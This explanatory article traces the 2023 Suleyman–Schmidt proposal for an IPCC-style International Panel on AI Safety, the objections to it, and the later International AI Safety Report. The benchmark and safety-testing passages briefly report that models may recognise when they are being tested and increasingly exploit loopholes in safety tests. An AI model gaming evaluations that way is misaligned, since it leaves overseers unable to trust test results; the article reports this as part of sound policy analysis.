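# The 2023 Suleyman–Schmidt proposal for an International Panel on AI Safety, an "IPCC for AI"

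## What was proposed in 2023, by whom, and the climate panel it copied

The International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) was a plan for a scientific body that would tell governments what artificial intelligence systems can do, what risks they pose and what is likely to come next. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed it in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, published in the Financial Times on 19 October 2023. Eight days later, they and five others signed a more formal outline. They modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments.

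### How the climate panel works

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. Its members are 195 governments. Their representatives make up the Panel and elect a Bureau at the start of each assessment cycle to guide the scientific work. One working group covers the physical science of the climate, another covers the impacts of warming and how to adapt to them, and a third covers ways of cutting emissions. Each group writes a report, and a synthesis report combines the three.

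The IPCC says it neither carries out research nor monitors climate data. Its authors read published research, along with government and industry reports where useful, and judge how strong the evidence is. They describe policy options without recommending any. Suleyman and Schmidt admired this restraint, arguing that a panel that stays out of primary research and policy proposals avoids the conflicts of interest that come with a more active role. But IPCC authors are working scientists who may be assessing some of their own papers, so the IPCC also relies on conflict-of-interest rules and several rounds of outside review.

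According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, a report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether to go ahead and, if so, sets the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors and submit detailed CVs, and each Bureau member marks first and second choices. Support staff use these choices to draft a list that balances disciplines, regions, men and women, and newcomers and experienced authors. The Bureau settles the final list and may add people who were not nominated but whose publications it knows. For the sixth assessment, it picked 743 people from about 2,827 nominations, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet on author selection. The authors volunteer their time.

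Outside experts volunteer to review the first draft. The authors revise it and send a second draft to both experts and governments, along with a first draft of the summary for policymakers, a short document setting out the main findings. Governments then get a final round of written comments on the summary alone. Authors must answer every comment on the first and second drafts in writing, and review editors check that they have taken the comments into account. When the report comes out, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies. The sixth assessment received 206,478 comments, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet, and fewer than 14,000 of them came in the final government round.

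Authors who disagree argue their points out in repeated working group meetings instead of voting, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes. If they still differ, they use a fixed vocabulary of likelihood to show how uncertain a finding is, and they may set out rival interpretations side by side.

Governments approve the summary for policymakers at the end of the process. Their delegates meet the authors in a plenary session and go through the summary line by line until the participating countries agree on the wording. The authors are there to make sure that every change is consistent with the underlying chapters. An IPCC (2024) factsheet distinguishes this from two looser procedures. Governments "adopt" the longer text of the synthesis report section by section, and they "accept" the full working-group reports as a whole, without negotiating the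 text. They therefore have more control over the wording of the summary than over the chapters that contain the evidence.

Governments also influence reports long before the final session. De Pryck, who observed plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, points out in *Governmental approval* that they decide whether a report will exist and when it will appear. Cycles usually take five to seven years. The seventh began in July 2023, three months before Suleyman and Schmidt published their article, and its synthesis report is not due until 2029 (Keating 2026, *Q&A*). Governments have still not agreed on dates for the three working-group reports that must come first. Some want all three in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in wanting the reports on impacts and emissions cuts published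 later, and countries that favour the delay argue that developing nations need more time for review.

In October 2026, a week of IPCC talks in Addis Ababa ended without agreement on a budget or a timetable for the AR7 reports. It was the sixth meeting in a row to fail on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports would be out in time for the stocktake only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026.

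### Earlier plans for an IPCC for AI

By October 2023 the idea of copying the IPCC for AI was five years old. On 7 June 2018 Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron, then the leaders of Canada and France, called for an international study group on AI in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). That December Trudeau and ministers from both countries announced a mandate for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community* (2019) lists this announcement among the panel's origins. The mandate published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada was broad. The panel would write assessments at its members' request and help guide AI policy, on matters from scientific advances to human rights, geopolitics and cultural diversity.

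At the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, every member except the United States supported the plan. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and to build a coalition that would isolate China. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the name then changed to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change.

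GPAI had 15 founding members and soon ran into trouble. Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the substantive work, which left the other members with little sense of ownership. Contributions were small, voluntary or in kind, and staff turned over often. The experts believed they were there to recommend policy, while several governments, including the American one, insisted that policy was their own job and wanted practical tools. From this experience, Brookings concludes that any new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the AI work of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation that had hosted its secretariat. It now has 46 member countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. It promotes responsible AI in general and never became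 the scientific panel that Canada and France had in mind.

Two proposals from 2023 came closer to what Suleyman and Schmidt would suggest. Mulgan and Siddarth, with colleagues at several universities and nonprofit groups, designed a Global AI Observatory, modeled on the IPCC but meant to work far faster and do more. It would keep a worldwide database of AI incidents and a register of the most consequential systems, run working groups on fields such as jobs and healthcare, offer countries model laws, and publish an annual report. Through the database and register, it would collect primary data, which the IPCC does not do. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, compared four possible international bodies. One of them, a Commission on Frontier AI, would build expert agreement on the opportunities and risks of the most capable general-purpose models.

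### From three regimes to one panel

Suleyman first set out the idea as part of a much more ambitious plan. He published it with Ian Bremmer, the founder and president of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, in *The AI power paradox*, a Foreign Affairs essay dated 16 August 2023. They argued that a handful of companies controlled AI and that states working alone could not write rules fast enough to keep up. They wanted the companies to take part in governing AI, and they proposed at least three governance regimes, each modelled on an existing institution.

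They proposed a global scientific body, modeled on the IPCC, to establish facts. It would regularly evaluate the state of AI, assess its risks, forecast scenarios and consider technical policy solutions. Its reports would inform international negotiations.

Bremmer and Suleyman borrowed from arms control to address the rivalry between the United States and China. The two governments would look for guardrails that a third party could propose and police, and inspectors would monitor and verify computing hardware, especially advanced chips and data centres. Bremmer and Suleyman did not expect this to be easy, since they believed both governments saw AI as a zero-sum contest.

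They proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board to handle crises. Its precedent was the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators watch for threats to the world's financial system. The Geotechnology Stability Board would deal directly with the large AI companies. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board would have the power to take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

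Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), a one-page version from the same month, names the fact-finding body the Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence and proposes that the UN convene it.

In October, Suleyman and Schmidt kept the panel but dropped the other two regimes, calling their proposal a "measured and above all achievable next step". They changed "Intergovernmental" to "International" and removed the UN's role. In August, Bremmer and Suleyman had made precaution their first principle and wanted developers to bear the burden of proving their systems safe. In October, Suleyman and Schmidt warned against "over-regulating" before lawmakers understood what AI was. These views are compatible, and both pairs of writers complained of how little lawmakers know. But a government could accept everything in the October article without limiting what companies build.

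The panel proposed in the article would answer basic questions about which AI models exist, what they can do, how they might develop over the next three years, and who has deployed which models and where. Companies could report to it as a trusted body even before any law required them to, and if they withheld full access, the panel would compile the publicly available information. Suleyman and Schmidt expected this work to cost little.

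They also wrote that IPAIS would work in the same way as the IPCC, with computer scientists and researchers in charge rather than political appointees or diplomats. Researchers do write the IPCC's reports, but governments elect its Bureau, set its timetable and approve its summaries. Suleyman and Schmidt did not say whether governments would do the same for IPAIS. They also wanted long-term monitoring and early warning, which goes beyond the IPCC's role, since the IPCC does no monitoring itself.

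### Who signed which document

Suleyman and Schmidt had already appeared together in September 2023, when Schmidt launched Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* at an event in New York, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). In mid-October the Telegraph reported on the proposed panel and named Reid Hoffman and Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar as additional backers. Hoffman had founded Inflection AI with Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and Cuéllar was a former justice of the Supreme Court of California.

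The Financial Times article followed on 19 October, two weeks before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where its authors hoped for a practical outcome. Suleyman's website credits the article to him and Schmidt alone, and PYMNTS's news report on it, *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change*, names the same two. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reports that soon afterwards Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which he and Suleyman helped found in 2010, also called for a body like the IPCC.

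On 27 October Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, restated the plan under seven names, with seven design principles and a short list of unsettled questions. They wrote that the panel would "initially" be a purely fact-finding exercise and that its success could lead to further cooperation, which left room for something like the August regimes to return. The three documents have different authors:

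| Person | Position in October 2023 | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder and chief executive of Inflection AI | Foreign Affairs essay, Financial Times article, Carnegie summary |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google | Financial Times article, Carnegie summary |
| Ian Bremmer | Founder and president of Eurasia Group | Foreign Affairs essay, Carnegie summary |
| Tino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment | Carnegie summary |
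| Jason Matheny | President of RAND, a US policy research organisation | Carnegie summary |
| Philip Zelikow | Historian, former executive director of the 9/11 Commission | Carnegie summary |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | Carnegie summary |

Suleyman and Amodei were thus running companies whose models the panel would have assessed.

Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the summary, from 2021 to 2026. But the Endowment takes no institutional positions on public policy, and it attributes the views in the summary to the seven authors. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, which published a version of the Global AI Observatory proposal in July 2023, is a different organisation.

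## The design choices and the objections to them

In the Carnegie summary, Suleyman and colleagues gave the panel seven design principles, none longer than two sentences:

| Principle | What it asks of the panel |
|---|---|
| Global engagement | Include experts from around the world, so that governments and companies trust the work |
| Science-led and expert-driven | Produce evidence-based analysis free of opinion and commercial bias, with people from companies, universities, government and civil society |
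| Focused | Deal with safety and security, and leave other AI questions to other bodies |
| Impartial | Protect companies' intellectual property, so that all the major developers feel comfortable sharing detailed information |
| Minimizing entanglement with politics | Take on no power to regulate or make policy, but earn enough trust to inform those who do |
| Internationally recognized benchmarks | Improve ways of gathering information about AI, and advance new standard measures of its progress |
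| Independent | Keep a stable funding base that allows complete independence of analysis |

The proposal left four matters for further discussion: long-term funding, broad international buy-in, the governance structure, and ways of protecting the panel's credibility from politicisation. It is clear about the qualities the panel should have but does not settle who would control it, including who would appoint its members or sign off its reports.

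### A narrow scope

Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel to focus on what current systems can do and how quickly they are improving. They thought this would keep it cheap and impartial. The Carnegie summary likewise limits the panel to safety and security. A small group can cover one subject quickly, and its members have less to disagree about. But some of the questions in the Financial Times article are much broader. Finding out who has deployed which models, and where, would require the panel to study hospitals, banks and schools, where many of the issues have little to do with the safety of frontier AI.

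The main objection to a narrow scope is political. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) drew on an expert workshop held that July by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It argues that a report on the risks of advanced AI alone implicitly puts those risks at the top of the world's agenda. Many governments, including those of China, France and low-income countries, worry more about missing out on the technology. Without their support, the report's findings may lead to little action. But a broader report would take longer and give governments more to fight over, and countries such as Britain and the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

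Pouget and colleagues therefore propose two reports. The UN would publish one every several years, covering a wide range of risks and benefits, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists would lead the other, an annual assessment of the risks of advanced AI, which is close to what Suleyman and Schmidt proposed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests dividing the work inside a single UN panel instead. One working group would cover capabilities and risks, and three others would cover AI's impacts, access to it, and sustainable development. This resembles the IPCC's structure and would give most governments something they care about. But Pouget and colleagues had warned that putting both kinds of report under one organisation could make the narrower one slower and less independent. A narrow panel makes sense if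 another body covers the other topics, as the Carnegie summary assumes.

### Scientists instead of diplomats

Suleyman and Schmidt wanted researchers in charge of the panel. The Carnegie summary adds people from companies, government and civil society, included for their knowledge. Neither the proposal nor the summary gives governments a vote on the wording of a report, which is the design's largest departure from the IPCC.

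Line-by-line approval by governments is slow, but it gives the IPCC part of its authority. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, the law professor Frazier (2024) argues that the IPCC earned its reputation for integrity by letting governments that would benefit from a milder assessment "poke and prod" at its findings. He says a version of the IPCC run by scientists alone was not viable because American officials did not want to hand authority over climate research to a body made up mainly of scientists. He expects governments to be just as reluctant over AI, and thinks that leaving them out would give them more reasons to ignore the findings. Hadrien Pouget and colleagues add that negotiating a report is useful in itself, because some of the same people go on to take part in other international talks. Pouget's essay *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the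 Scientists* calls scientific independence "often a recipe for political irrelevance".

Government involvement can also distort the science, though critics disagree about the direction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who noted that the IPCC's consensus process had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. They also noted that its reports had historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. They expected a similar body for AI to face similar pressure.

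The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the opposite complaint. Jessica Melugin, the director of its technology centre, wrote in a Fox News opinion piece that political representatives politicise the IPCC's final reports by helping to write them, and that the IPCC's summaries sensationalise the science. Her colleague James Broughel, quoted in CEI's *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, said the IPCC emphasises risks and plays down uncertainties. He added that official statements from such bodies encourage groupthink and marginalise sceptics, and he called an IPCC for AI a "historic mistake". Neither gives a specific summary as an example.

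Melugin's complaint about politicians is an argument for the 2023 design, which keeps them away from the text. It is harder to answer her complaint that the IPCC selects authors through an opaque process and fails to include a diverse range of views. The IPCC at least publishes a procedure for nominating and selecting authors, while the two October texts don't include one.

Norman Lewis was also concerned about the choice of experts when he attacked the proposal in *AI hysteria is out of control*, published in the online magazine Spiked five days after the Financial Times article. He agreed that politicians were confused about AI but blamed the experts for much of the alarm. His main example was Ian Hogarth, chair of the British government's AI taskforce, who had warned that "God-like AI" could destroy the human race. Lewis thought a panel of such people would entrench their fears in policy.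 He called the IPCC a "debate-ender" and predicted that an AI version would move the argument out of public view and into technology companies and government agencies.

Lewis misread the proposal as a plan for a panel that would regulate AI, when Suleyman and Schmidt had ruled out even policy proposals. Part of his case is also out of date. He wrote that no computer could transform the world around it without supervision, and that AI was "a million miles away" from having agency. By mid-2026 AI agents could browse the web, run code and operate entire computers with less and less human oversight, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

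But Lewis was right to ask which experts would sit on the panel. Specialists disagree so sharply about AI that whoever picks the members can largely determine the conclusions. Frazier, who supports an IPCC for AI, wants any such body to include both researchers who worry about near-term harms such as biased algorithms and those who worry about catastrophe, because otherwise one side may refuse to take part. Suleyman and colleagues asked for an "actionable scientific consensus" and, unlike the IPCC, made no provision for dissenting views.

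### Policy options and missing benchmarks

Although Suleyman and Schmidt ruled out primary research and policy proposals, they wanted the panel to "keep tabs on both technical and policy solutions". It could do this by describing policies without recommending any, as the IPCC does. In practice, the two would be hard to separate, because if the panel found that one safety rule works and another does not, most readers would take that as advice. The panel would also have little evidence for such findings. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

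Melugin goes further, arguing that no small group can take in all the knowledge spread among engineers, users and entrepreneurs, and that markets deal with this problem better than state planners do. Her argument is stronger against a regulator than against a panel that only reports, but it does apply to forecasts, and Suleyman and Schmidt wanted the panel to estimate what models might be able to do in three years.

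The Carnegie summary creates a more serious tension by proposing that the panel rely on agreed metrics and, where these are absent, "help produce them". It also proposes that the panel advance new benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Building a benchmark is primary research, because someone has to choose the tasks, run the models and decide what a given score means. A panel that did this would end up assessing evidence from its own tests, which is the kind of conflict of interest that Suleyman and Schmidt had hoped to avoid. The IPCC has less need to do such research because weather services and space agencies measure the climate for it.

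Testing models would also be expensive, because benchmarks quickly become outdated. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the UN panel. Some models may have memorised the answers to public tests during training, and some may recognise that they are being tested. Evaluators are therefore moving towards tests in which a model carries out a task in a working environment. These cost more to build than question-and-answer tests, and few organisations have invested enough in them.

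The panel could identify the missing measurements and leave others to develop them. The Carnegie summary mentions a network of safety institutes that would do research directly, and "help produce" could mean only working with those institutes. This role would also fit Bommasani's 2025 finding that there were several mechanisms for generating evidence on AI and a few new ones for synthesising it, but none for forming a scientific consensus.

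### Evidence that companies hold

The IPCC mostly assesses published work, so its readers can look up the same papers. But Pouget and colleagues note that much of the latest data on what frontier AI systems can do and how people use them is proprietary. Companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the UN panel. Even public AI research often appears without peer review because the field moves so fast.

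Suleyman and Schmidt relied on companies' trust in the panel, which they hoped to strengthen by promising to protect intellectual property. But a company that reports voluntarily can choose what to report and can stop if it dislikes the findings. Pouget and colleagues warn that commercial competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest could affect what companies hand over. In July 2026 the UN panel found that, despite some legally required disclosures, government experts still mainly received the test data that developers chose to share. Developers also largely designed the safety tests themselves.

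Confidential evidence creates a further problem, because readers would have to take the panel's word for any finding based on a company's internal tests. The participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested sharing general findings widely while giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. They also wanted a neutral third party, outside both government and industry, to handle the information. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they described as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. Some participants suggested protecting companies from legal liability when they disclose a danger before they have fixed it. These measures would make the 2023 idea more practical, but the legal protection would require governments to pass laws.

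Another concern is that Suleyman and Amodei were proposing an assessor for their own industry, one with no power to demand information and a duty to protect company secrets. Lewis accused AI experts in general of spreading fear out of self-interest, and said the real purpose of licensing advanced AI was to lock in the advantages of the existing technology giants. The accusation does not quite fit the panel, which would not have issued licences. A milder objection that does apply is that companies gain if a friendly scientific body replaces regulation.

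On the other hand, the IPCC has no regulatory power either. Five of the seven signatories did not run AI companies, and people who do run them know what evidence exists. The proposal asked for analysis free of commercial bias but gave no rules to secure it, such as whether a company's employees could sit on the panel or the company could help fund it. Jackson and colleagues' participants thought that the same organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them.

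The panel would also need information from rival countries. According to the UN panel, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Melugin doubts that China would cooperate, given its race with the United States for supremacy in AI. She also distrusts Europe, citing the EU's fines on American technology companies, including $1.3 billion for Meta. She writes that it is hard to imagine either China or Europe acting impartially on the panel.

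The 2023 design would give the seats to experts and keep diplomats out of the drafting, so this objection only partly applies. But the panel would still need diplomacy, because governments could block its access to evidence. Frazier notes that American law prevents even Japanese nationals from contributing to sensitive research sponsored by the United States. An American company could hardly give detailed information about its best model to a panel with Chinese members without the US government's approval.

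### How quickly a report goes out of date

Suleyman and Schmidt asked for "timely" and regular assessments, and the Carnegie summary also uses the word "regularly", but neither text gives an interval. The IPCC's cycle of five to seven years is far too slow for AI.

A study cited by the UN panel shows how much too slow. It found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) described this as a doubling of "task complexity", but the study measures only how long a human expert would need to do software engineering and research tasks. The data, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, show task length doubling every 6.6 months on the longer trend and every 4.6 months since October 2024.

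To find the number of doublings between two reports, divide the months between them by the months each doubling takes. A year contains between 12 ÷ 7 and 12 ÷ 4 doublings, or about 1.7 to 3. Six years contain between 72 ÷ 7 and 72 ÷ 4, or about 10 to 18. Each doubling multiplies the task length by two:

| Time between reports | Doublings | Growth in task length | A one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
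| 1 year | 1.7 to 3 | about 3 to 8 times | 3 to 8 hours |
| 6 years | 10 to 18 | about 1,250 to 262,000 times | 1,250 to 262,000 hours |

This calculation is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will hold for that long. At 2,000 working hours a year, the last range runs from about seven months of one person's work to 131 years, which is too wide to plan around. But even at the slower rate, a six-year-old report would be useless as a guide to current systems. Annual reports would also lag behind. At the same rates, if their evidence were six months old at publication, the task length would already have grown by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8.

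Jackson and colleagues' workshop discussed this problem for risk models, which are structured estimates of how AI could cause harm. Participants generally agreed that updates should follow important new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, and not just a fixed calendar. A panel could do the same by adding short updates to an annual report. It would then have less time for outside review, and almost none for governments to negotiate the text line by line. The need for speed is perhaps the best argument for leaving governments out of the drafting, even if the panel would have less authority as a result.

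### Money, and the comparison with CERN

Suleyman and Schmidt expected the panel to cost little, but the IPCC is cheap because its authors are volunteers. Frazier reports that about 25 countries fund it voluntarily and that most of the budget pays for flying experts to meetings. He regards this arrangement as a warning. In 2017, when the first Trump administration withdrew American support of about $2 million a year, the IPCC lost nearly half of its operating budget and had to draw on its reserves and ask other countries for more money.

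An AI panel would probably need more money than the IPCC. Frazier doubts that many AI experts would work unpaid for weeks or months when they have so many lucrative alternatives. He also suspects that IPCC authors volunteer only because assessments are six or seven years apart, and even then they have called the work "intense, stressful, and unsustainable". The panel may also need technical infrastructure to check AI research. The Carnegie summary calls for stable funding but does not say where it should come from. Money from AI companies would undermine the panel's independence, and money from a few governments could disappear after an election. The UN panel thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for contributions that made its work possible.

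Despite these difficulties, Frazier considers an IPCC for AI more feasible than the main alternative, a "CERN for AI". CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, where member states pool money, equipment and scientists. An AI version would gather researchers in one place to study advanced systems directly. It could produce new evidence, which a panel modelled on the IPCC cannot.

Frazier thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work because countries would not share enough resources. Several of CERN's members mothballed their own physics laboratories and moved the staff and money to CERN. With AI, governments are competing for the same resources. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to limit their own exports, while France and South Korea have been trying to build leading AI industries of their own. An IPCC for AI would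 need fewer resources and would let researchers stay where they are.

Frazier's paper appeared in a series that Meta helped fund, although Meta had no say in the paper's topic or contents. He bases his conclusion on the history of the two institutions and does not think either is a perfect fit for AI. His support for the model depends on national governments having some control over the research and committing substantial money to it every year, conditions that the 2023 proposal does not meet.

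## The summit route: the International AI Safety Report

A week after the Financial Times article, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made a similar proposal. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on 26 October, he said that governments should take inspiration from the IPCC. He wanted the countries and organisations attending his AI safety summit at Bletchley Park to nominate a "truly global expert panel" to publish a report on the state of AI science.

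On 2 November, the second day of the summit, Sunak announced an agreement to support a report on frontier AI. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would chair the report, which would summarise existing research without producing new material or recommending policies. China was among the countries that agreed, although Quartz reported that it did not attend the second day.

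At the time of the speech, Sunak had wanted the countries' nominees to publish the report, but under the agreement they would only advise Bengio and a group of academics. This put scientists in charge, as Suleyman and Schmidt had wanted.

### Did the 2023 proposal have any influence?

There are some reasons to suspect that it did. The Telegraph reported in mid-October that the backers of IPAIS planned to present it at the summit. The chief executives of two companies there, Anthropic and Inflection AI, signed the Carnegie summary. Both plans copied the IPCC, focused on safety and left policy to governments.

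But none of the main official documents mentions Suleyman, Schmidt or IPAIS. Sunak named only the IPCC in his speech. So did *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the government's announcement of the first full report, and *Our fourth progress report* (2024), from the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body.

The shared model is weak evidence of the article's influence, because people had been suggesting an IPCC for AI since 2018. The timing is not much stronger evidence, because a week is very little time for a government to devise such a plan and prepare other countries for it. Officials may have been working on it before the article came out. The article could have helped Sunak's case, but these documents don't show that it did.

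### Who controls the report

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair, Bengio, appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording. The two October texts on IPAIS had not settled any of this.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country nominates one person. The panel should meet at least twice while each report is being written, and its members comment on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, Bengio decides, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government can therefore record an objection, but it cannot block a sentence as it could at the IPCC. Ireland's representative recorded a concern in 2024 that the interim report's general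 tone was "excessively negative".

Many of the nominees are academics, but the members listed in July 2025 in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* also included Canada's chief science adviser, the chief technology officer of Sony and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Officials can therefore comment on the science without controlling it.

The report is less independent of the British government than of other governments. In the foreword to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it was important to him that Britain had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also states that neither industry nor government influenced the content. But Britain commissioned the report, chose its chair and owns the copyright. Its AI Security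 Institute hosts the secretariat, which also includes staff from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated. Neither the 2023 commission nor the 2025 launch announcement gives a cost. A change in British policy could leave the report without staff. The Carnegie summary favoured stable funding as a way to avoid this kind of dependence.

The writers may cite work without peer review if they consider it high-quality, but they have no special access to company information. Pouget and colleagues point out that the process relied solely on published sources and had no way to take in proprietary or classified data. This falls well short of the confidential reporting Suleyman and Schmidt had in mind, though it means readers can look up the evidence themselves.

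Companies can still comment on drafts, but the writers decide which comments to accept. The second full report lists 18 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. RAND and the Carnegie Endowment also reviewed it, and Cuéllar was an informal reviewer, so several of the people and organisations behind IPAIS have had a small part in the report.

### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

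The first commission was for a single report in two versions. Bengio's team published the interim version in May 2024, before a summit in Seoul, with contributions from 75 experts. The team limited it to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and was open about how much the experts disagreed. Some thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely.

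The full version followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. By then the number of experts had grown to 100, and the OECD had joined the 30 countries, the EU and the UN on the advisory panel. The report covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how developers and governments can reduce them.

The team published short "key updates" in October and November 2025. They said the field was moving too fast for one annual report to keep up, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the November update, on risk management, found that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but that nobody could be sure how well the frameworks worked in practice.

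The second full report came out in February 2026 and runs to 220 pages. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They also found that safety testing before release had become harder, partly because models exploited loopholes in the tests more often.

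The International AI Safety Report describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. A scientific assessment can shorten the wait by collecting what is known, but it cannot supply data that nobody has gathered or that companies have not published.

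The main change in 2026 was to limit the report to "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had included. Bengio's reasons were that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel. The change brings the report closer to the Carnegie summary's focus on safety and security, though it still has chapters on jobs and on human autonomy.

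Bengio's team also tried to look further ahead, as Suleyman and Schmidt had wanted their panel to do. The team used new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to set out scenarios up to 2030, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a dramatic acceleration if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A government could use the scenarios to check whether its plans would work in each one, but they give little help in deciding which to expect.

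### The United States leaves, and the next edition

American officials sat on the advisory panel for the interim report, and the United States still had a nominee in July 2025, but by February 2026 it was no longer represented. The other 29 countries remained, including China, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. It is unclear whether American officials objected to the content or whether this was part of a wider retreat from international agreements. In January the United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

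The report could go ahead anyway because no government has to approve it. But most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, and an assessment without the US government's support is less likely to affect what they do.

No third edition appears to have been publicly announced by early December 2026. In January 2025 the British government agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a suitable long-term home, with Bengio staying on as chair for that year. He went on to chair the 2026 edition and now also co-chairs the UN's panel, according to Mila (2026).

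### Why Pouget and colleagues wanted two reports

In 2024, between the interim and full versions of the first report, the Carnegie Endowment published a study by Pouget and colleagues that started from the search for a permanent home. They praised the interim report as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, but thought it covered too little of AI, neglected the benefits and involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich.

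They did not think a better design could fix all of this at once. An ideal assessment would appear at least once a year, meet high scientific standards, cover every important issue and be accepted by governments everywhere, but these aims conflict. Covering more issues slows the work, and so does checking company data and unreviewed papers rigorously. Governments that help to write a report are more likely to accept it, but they may water it down, particularly on how likely future events are, where the evidence is weakest.

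Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single institution can do the whole job, but they concede that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the best choice. Their argument is about trade-offs, and it amounts to saying that one body would do the job worse than two.

#### A UN report written with governments

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to use its main advantage, its nearly universal membership. The UN's broad report would follow the IPCC's model. They admitted that this might be too ambitious, since later bodies have not matched the IPCC's influence and the IPCC itself has become more politicised. The IPCC's failure to agree on a timetable in 2026 supports their caution.

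Pouget and colleagues considered two looser models. At IPBES, the UN-backed platform that assesses biodiversity, governments approve summaries in less detail, and authors can draw on indigenous knowledge and unreviewed reports. But a 2019 review suggested it needed to do more to inform policy. At UNSCEAR, the UN committee on atomic radiation, governments comment on reports without approving them. They thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids economic questions, and only 31 countries are members.

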